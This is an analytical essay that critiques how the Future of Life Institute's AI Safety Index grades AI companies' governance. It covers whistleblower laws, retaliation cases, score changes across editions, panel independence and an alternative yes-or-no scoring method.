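| Don't retaliate against covered employees who tell authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law | SB 53, SB 315 | External reporting rights; reports to AI safety bodies |
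| Provide an anonymous internal channel | SB 53, SB 315 | Anonymous two-way reporting |
| Update the whistleblower every month | SB 53, SB 315 | Feedback within three months |
| Report to officers and directors every quarter | SB 53 | None |
| Remind workers of the policy every year and make it easy to find | EU Code (example) | Policy accessibility; staff training |

FLI's standard is broader than the state laws in most respects. FLI asks companies to protect suppliers, former employees and, in some circumstances, people who go to the media. Transformer reported that SB 53 covers a narrower group of employees than the vetoed SB 1047 and sets a higher threshold for what they can disclose.

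But the laws are stricter than FLI's criteria on updates. A company could get full marks from FLI for replying within three months and still break a legal duty to reply every month. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy had no explicit commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or an annual notice of employees' rights, though it noted that OpenAI might do these things in practice.

The laws also cast doubt on some of FLI's ratings. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all scored 0 for anonymous two-way reporting in Summer 2026, but a developer would struggle to give an anonymous whistleblower the legally required monthly updates without such a channel. It is more likely that FLI's ratings are wrong or its evidence is incomplete than that several large companies are ignoring a basic legal duty.

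The most important omission from the 29 items is whether staff could enforce the policy, so a company could score 10 on every item and still leave a dismissed employee with little to take to court. AIWI warns that an internal policy usually creates no legal rights unless the company says so, and that American employers typically reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. Federal law doesn't make up for this. The US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a major financial law, doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report only internally and not to the SEC. A Senate bill specifically to protect AI whistleblowers had not passed when AIWI wrote in January 2026.

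### Reporting culture and track record

The third indicator covers what companies do in practice. FLI collects whistleblowing cases, non-disparagement agreements, leaks, resignations over safety, and leaders' statements about dissent. FLI gives no numerical score, so reviewers have to judge the evidence themselves.

Under FLI's description of good practice, at least 70% of staff agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear. There has been no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months, and there are few leaks. The company promises not to enforce old non-disparagement agreements on safety matters, and its leaders praise internal critics. FLI says reviewers should give evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older evidence, so that companies benefit from reform.

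The 70% test would be the most useful, but FLI has no staff survey from any of the companies. The test on leaks is ambiguous because leaks may be rare either when a company deals with problems internally or when its staff are afraid. In January 2025 Meta warned employees that it would punish leakers, including by dismissing them, and it later fired about 20 people, so an end to leaks there would be weak evidence of a healthy culture.

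OpenAI's record has the clearest connection to AI safety. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements let the company cancel departing employees' vested equity if they criticised it. OpenAI removed the clauses and said it had never used them to take back equity. Sam Altman apologised, but the Future of Life Institute says leaked documents later showed that he had signed off on the wording. In July anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements illegally stopped staff from alerting regulators. Transformer reported that OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such disclosures.

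Several safety researchers also left OpenAI that year. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned and complained that safety had taken second place to products. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the same team, said OpenAI had fired him for sending board members a memo about security gaps. OpenAI said it had fired him for leaking confidential information.

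OpenAI has since improved its written terms. In its response to the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 survey, the company said it no longer used non-disparagement clauses except in specific mutual agreements. It acknowledged that confidentiality clauses could still restrict some public disclosures, but not reports to regulators. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. It said in mid-2024 that the practice conflicted with its mission, began removing the clauses and promised not to enforce them against former staff who raised safety concerns.

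Meta has been more aggressive. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published a memoir in 2025 and told Congress that the company had cooperated with China's government and misled lawmakers. Meta invoked a non-disparagement clause in her 2017 severance agreement and won an emergency arbitration order that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta replied that she signed the agreement voluntarily and must abide by it. Meta also said the order doesn't prevent her from speaking to Congress.

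Wynn-Williams's allegations aren't about AI, and she is far from the only such case. The Summer 2026 sheet from the Future of Life Institute describes seven individual disputes or leaks. Three involve AI:

- OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, and gave sexual discrimination as the reason.
- A Google DeepMind engineer says the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel, which Google disputes.
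- xAI employees leaked details of a project that used recordings of their faces to train Grok.

The other four are the Wynn-Williams case, two complaints about managers at Google and a 2021 sexual assault case at Alibaba. None of the seven is about a catastrophic risk or a breach of a safety framework.

These cases still have some value, because a company that punishes someone for reporting harassment might well punish someone for reporting a dangerous model. But Google and Meta employ many more people than Anthropic, so they will have more workplace disputes even if they treat staff equally well. One of the Google complaints deserves very little weight, because a tribunal judge dismissed all three of the employee's claims.

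The sheet now gives the most relevant evidence less space and weight. FLI covers OpenAI's 2024 resignations and exit agreements in a single sentence, and most of those events count for half as much because they are more than 24 months old. It also gives one sentence to Google's earlier disputes over AI research. One of these involved Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team and left in 2020 after objecting to a demand that she retract a paper on the risks of language models. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. A reviewer judging how these companies treat people who raise concerns about AI would benefit from reading FLI's Summer 2025 entries as well as the latest ones.

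## How the companies scored and how far the grades can be trusted

Anthropic has had the highest governance grade in all four editions, while Google DeepMind has never scored above a C- or Meta above a D+. Most of the other companies' grades have varied a lot. The table lists every governance grade, with the underlying score in brackets where the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published one.

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
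|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.42) | A- (3.70) | B- (2.82) | B |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.43) | C- (1.70) | C+ (2.54) | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.68) | D (1.00) | C- (1.80) | C- |
| Meta | D- (0.80) | D- (0.85) | D (1.28) | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D+ (1.34) | D- |
| xAI | F (0.57) | C- (1.85) | D (1.20) | F |
| Z.ai | D (1.18) | D+ (1.35) | D (1.08) | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D+ (1.35) | D (1.14) | F |
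| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F |

The letters can exaggerate small differences. Google DeepMind's 1.68 in December 2024 was a D+, while OpenAI's 1.70 seven months later was a C-.

### The reviewers' reasons

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), reviewers praised the care that Anthropic's founders had put into the company's structure. They liked OpenAI's original nonprofit form but worried about its shift towards profit and the safety teams it had disbanded. They thought Alphabet's commercial priorities limited Google DeepMind's freedom to put safety first. Zhipu AI got some credit for following Chinese safety rules and sharing risk data with the authorities. Reviewers also criticised Meta for releasing advanced models that others had misused, and xAI for publishing no substantial risk assessments, though both criticisms fall well outside governance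 as FLI now defines it.

The reasons given for the Summer 2025 grades mostly concerned legal structure, lobbying and whistleblowing. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), reviewers credited Anthropic for its Long-Term Benefit Trust and its positions on legislation, and xAI's chief executive for supporting SB 1047. They saw OpenAI's planned restructuring as a step away from its mission, and faulted Google DeepMind and Meta for past retaliation. FLI gave no reasons for Zhipu AI's and DeepSeek's D+ grades.

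The Winter 2025 explanation from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) mostly describes what each company had disclosed. FLI's statement that Google DeepMind had "received the highest overall governance-quality assessment" could easily mislead readers, because the company's governance grade was a C-. FLI presumably meant the policy quality score for whistleblowing, where Google DeepMind came first.

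By Summer 2026, the published reasons for the grades covered only whistleblowing, not legal structure. Reviewers gave credit for policies that covered AI-specific concerns and offered several reporting channels. But they found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. They criticized Meta most sharply, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which all got an F. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that no retaliation had been reported either.

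### How many people gave the grades

FLI doesn't publish how many reviewers graded governance, but the second decimal of each score can help narrow down the number. Each letter grade is worth a whole number of tenths, so the average of two grades always has 0 or 5 as its second decimal, and the average of five always has an even digit there.

All seven Summer 2025 governance scores end in 0 or 5, which suggests that only two people graded the domain. Four or six graders could have produced the same scores, but that would have been quite a coincidence. All eight Winter 2025 scores end in an even digit. The full panel had eight members, and under normal rounding only a group of five graders could have produced all of these scores. FLI reported at least four graders per domain for December 2024. The Summer 2026 letter grades are too coarse to check this way.

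The number of graders matters a lot when comparing editions. If one grader changes a C to a B, the average rises by 0.5 when there are two graders, enough to change the letter grade, but by only 0.2 when there are five.

### What lies behind the changes

Anthropic's score rose by 1.28 points between December 2024 and July 2025, to 3.70, although its legal structure stayed the same. Most of the rise probably came from changes in FLI's method. FLI added lobbying to the domain, and reviewers liked Anthropic's lobbying record. It also dropped the indicator on boards, where Anthropic had only one independent director out of four. If there were two graders in July, both must have given Anthropic an A-, because no other pair of grades averages 3.70.

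The fall to a B- in Winter 2025 is just as hard to attribute to the company. Anthropic had answered FLI's survey for the first time and promised to publish its whistleblowing policy, and FLI knew of no new cases of retaliation. But the domain no longer had a separate indicator for lobbying, and the number of graders had apparently risen from two to five. Anthropic may still have got some credit for endorsing California's SB 53, because FLI listed the endorsement under reporting culture, citing the law's protections for whistleblowers. FLI also criticised Anthropic in that edition for starting to train on user conversations by default, but that comes under a different domain, Current Harms.

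The rise to a B in Summer 2026 is more likely to reflect a real improvement, because the indicators were the same and Anthropic had published its policy. But a B starts at 3.0, so the score may have risen by as little as 0.18, which a single reviewer could account for.

Z.ai and DeepSeek both fell from a D+ to a D and then an F, though almost no new evidence emerged against either. FLI found no public whistleblowing policy at either company in any of these editions, and it still knows of no whistleblowing cases or disputes over non-disparagement agreements at either.

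Z.ai's and DeepSeek's grades first dropped when FLI removed lobbying from the domain and more people graded it. The indicators didn't change between the editions before and after the second drop. Z.ai's survey replies added nothing on whistleblowing in either of the last two editions, and DeepSeek has never replied, which leaves the reviewers as the explanation. Either the new panel was harsher, or some of the same people became less willing to give a D for a blank entry, and FLI doesn't publish enough to tell which. The F may well be the more accurate grade under FLI's scale, which reserves it for companies with no credible accountability framework, but it isn't evidence that either company got worse.

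The Summer 2026 sheet also omits an answer Z.ai gave in the 2024 survey by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The company said that current and former staff could raise risks anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, but the sheet gives it 0 for anonymous reporting. The answer was old and unverified, but FLI reused xAI's survey answers from the previous edition when xAI didn't reply.

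xAI's answers to FLI's questions supported the F it received in December 2024. When FLI asked whether an internal body reviewed decisions to deploy powerful models, xAI replied "Not E's style", presumably referring to Elon Musk. On internal audits, it replied "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings". FLI dropped the indicators on internal review and the board before the next edition, and xAI's grade rose to a C-. Musk's support for SB 1047 and FLI's mistaken belief that xAI was still a benefit corporation also helped the grade.

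In Winter 2025 FLI corrected its mistake about xAI's benefit-corporation status and moved lobbying out of this domain, and xAI fell to a D. xAI had given up that status before the first edition came out, so the correction reflected old conduct that FLI had only just learned about. In Summer 2026 xAI fell again, to an F. By then SpaceX had bought the company, xAI had stopped answering the survey and the panel had changed, but xAI's policy quality score was the same as before. FLI's published reasons don't show which of these changes mattered.

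In its instructions for the December 2024 grades, FLI told reviewers that it would add a third of a grade step to the averages of xAI and Zhipu AI because they were smaller and behind the leaders. It later dropped the bonus for simplicity. FLI says this didn't affect the ranking, but any reviewer who had allowed for the bonus would have graded both companies a little too harshly.

OpenAI's rise to a C+ in Winter 2025 followed the decision to keep the nonprofit in control, although the removal of lobbying probably also helped. Its fall to a C is more surprising because OpenAI had broadened its whistleblowing policy, and its quality score had risen from 4.8 to 5.4. The main new evidence against OpenAI, which reviewers cited, was the disputed dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, the executive who had opposed the planned erotica feature. That one case seems a weak basis for a fall of more than 0.2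 points, so differences between the panels may have contributed.

### Why Anthropic and Google DeepMind are so far apart

In Summer 2026, Google DeepMind scored 5.6 for policy quality and Anthropic scored 5.7. Correcting FLI's arithmetic puts Google DeepMind slightly ahead. Yet Anthropic got a B and Google DeepMind a C-, a gap of 1.0 to 1.6 grade points.

The two grades are compatible because policy quality is only one of four indicators, and Anthropic did better on the other three. It is a public benefit corporation with a trust that can appoint directors, while FLI describes Google DeepMind as part of a for-profit company. Anthropic has published a whistleblowing policy, and Google DeepMind hasn't. FLI also lists several disputes between Google and its staff, but no recent ones at Anthropic.

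In Winter 2025, when neither company had published a policy, Anthropic was 1.02 points ahead of Google DeepMind, even though Google DeepMind had the higher quality score (4.9 against 4.7). Legal structure and track record must therefore have accounted for most of the gap at that time, unless reviewers gave Anthropic a lot of credit for promising to publish.

Some gap between Anthropic's and Google's grades is justified, because Anthropic's trust and published policy are real advantages that outsiders can check. The difference in their track records deserves less weight because Google is so much larger. Reviewers may have taken this into account, but readers can't tell whether they did, or whether the gap should be half a point or a point and a half.

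### Free weighting and hidden disagreement

Letting reviewers choose their own weights avoids the false precision of a fixed formula, since nobody knows how many points a trust like Anthropic's should be worth compared with an anonymous hotline. Experts can also notice when a company's written policy looks good but the company punishes people who use it.

Because reviewers can weight the evidence flexibly, two of them can agree on every fact and still give very different grades. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in Summer 2025 that flexible weighting "may introduce inconsistencies", and told readers to treat the Index as one input among many. To reduce the problem, it uses a shared grading scale and, in Winter 2025, a minimum of three graders per domain. Both help, but neither shows how much the graders disagreed. If two people graded xAI in Summer 2025, its score of 1.85 could have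 come from a C and a C-, or from a B and a D-.

FLI could fix most of this by publishing the number of graders and the highest and lowest grade for each company, without naming the graders. Until it does, any governance ranking that depends on a few tenths of a point deserves scepticism.

### Missing evidence and Chinese companies

FLI accepts that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It tries to choose indicators on which public evidence shows differences. This works reasonably well for the large American companies but badly for those at the bottom of the table, where several grades depend almost entirely on how a reviewer treats missing information. Mistral, for example, got an F. It says it has a formal whistleblowing policy and an anonymous channel, but outsiders can't read the policy.

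The companies' replies from 2024 don't help much in testing the grading method. None of the replies that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) printed objects to how it grades, but FLI shortened the emails to "content-related information" and may have cut objections.

In Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute called its method "rather Western-centric" because the method rewards self-governance and voluntary disclosure, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture. The institute added that China already regulated generative AI, which gave companies there less reason to regulate themselves, and that language barriers might have affected its research.

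To remedy this, in Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began giving reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain and added the Beijing-based Yi Zeng to the panel. The summaries are useful in some domains. For example, reviewers praised Chinese companies for complying with mandatory rules on labelling AI-generated content. But the governance summary only notes that China has no framework for protecting whistleblowers, which may explain why a company lacks a whistleblowing policy but gives reviewers nothing to credit. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all have lower governance grades now than when FLI first graded them.

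Those grades can reasonably be defended. An engineer in Hangzhou needs protection from retaliation as much as one in San Francisco does, and arguably more if the law offers none. Low grades also aren't limited to Chinese companies, since Mistral got an F. The criticism of what the domain leaves out is stronger. In 2024 reviewers could credit Zhipu AI for sharing risk data with the government, which is a form of accountability, but none of the four current indicators covers it.

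In Summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek the same recommendations, word for word, which also suggests that it knows little about them individually.

### Independence

FLI says it chooses reviewers without conflicts of interest. It seems to mean mainly commercial conflicts, since it said in 2024 that it had favoured academics and nonprofit leaders for this reason. The first panel didn't fully meet even that standard, because it included Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had previously been a visiting researcher at Google and an intern at DeepMind.

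Campaigning by panel members and FLI is a bigger concern. Sneha Revanur has served on every panel, and her organisation, Encode, co-sponsored SB 1047. In Summer 2025, the panel lowered companies' governance grades for opposing that bill. David Krueger, another permanent member, includes advocacy in his description of his work. FLI itself campaigns for strict limits on the most advanced AI. A company that opposes such limits could fairly complain that its political opponents choose what the index measures and help to grade the company.

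FLI also received $10 million for AI safety research in 2015 from Elon Musk, who heads xAI, one of the companies it grades. There is little sign that the donation has helped xAI, which has received an F in two of the four editions. FLI's mistake about xAI's legal status favoured the company, but xAI was making the same false claim in court, which is a more ordinary explanation than bias.

It would be hard to assemble a panel of AI governance experts who had no views on AI regulation, and people who have worked on a bill know a lot about who lobbied against it. Moving lobbying to another domain has reduced the problem for governance grades, although FLI didn't move it for that reason. It would be better for reviewers to declare their positions on the laws and restructurings they assess, and to let others grade any they have campaigned on. Because FLI keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders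 can't check whether campaigners grade differently from other reviewers.

### Yes-or-no criteria as an alternative

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a very different method in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split eight commitments that AI companies had made to the White House into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had an insider threat detection programme, and answered each question for 16 companies. A company got 1 if its own public documents showed that it had met the criterion, and 0 otherwise.

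OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 out of 30), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), averaging 17%, with 11 companies scoring 0.

The main advantage is that outsiders can check the result. Someone who thinks OpenAI deserves 24 points can point to the answer they think is wrong, and someone who cares more about security can reweight the answers. Wang and colleagues also argue that narrow criteria reduce subjective judgement, though they don't remove it. Scorers disagreed about some answers and had to refine the criteria during scoring, and a question such as whether a company "advances" safety research is still very open to interpretation.

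The authors accept that yes-or-no answers can be reductive. A company with a few safety papers and one with a large research programme could both get 1. The method also shares FLI's problem with undisclosed work, because a company that does something in private gets 0 for it.

Wang and colleagues also ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so that companies would control their own scores. This drawback would matter even more for governance, because FLI's indicator on track record would lose most of its evidence. Meta's legal action against Sarah Wynn-Williams would count only if Meta publicised it, and OpenAI's exit agreements would have stayed out of its score until OpenAI discussed them.

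Which company comes first can depend on the method. OpenAI led the White House ranking, but FLI's panel placed it third of six overall, with a D+. Both projects stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, about a month apart. They measured different things, so neither result refutes the other, but a high score for documented commitments doesn't guarantee a good grade from experts.

For governance, a mixture of factual checks and reviewers' judgement would probably work better than either alone. Outsiders can check whether a trust can remove directors, who holds most of the votes and whether a whistleblowing policy is public. Reviewers could then concentrate on questions that need judgement, such as whether a company fired someone for raising a concern or for a legitimate reason.
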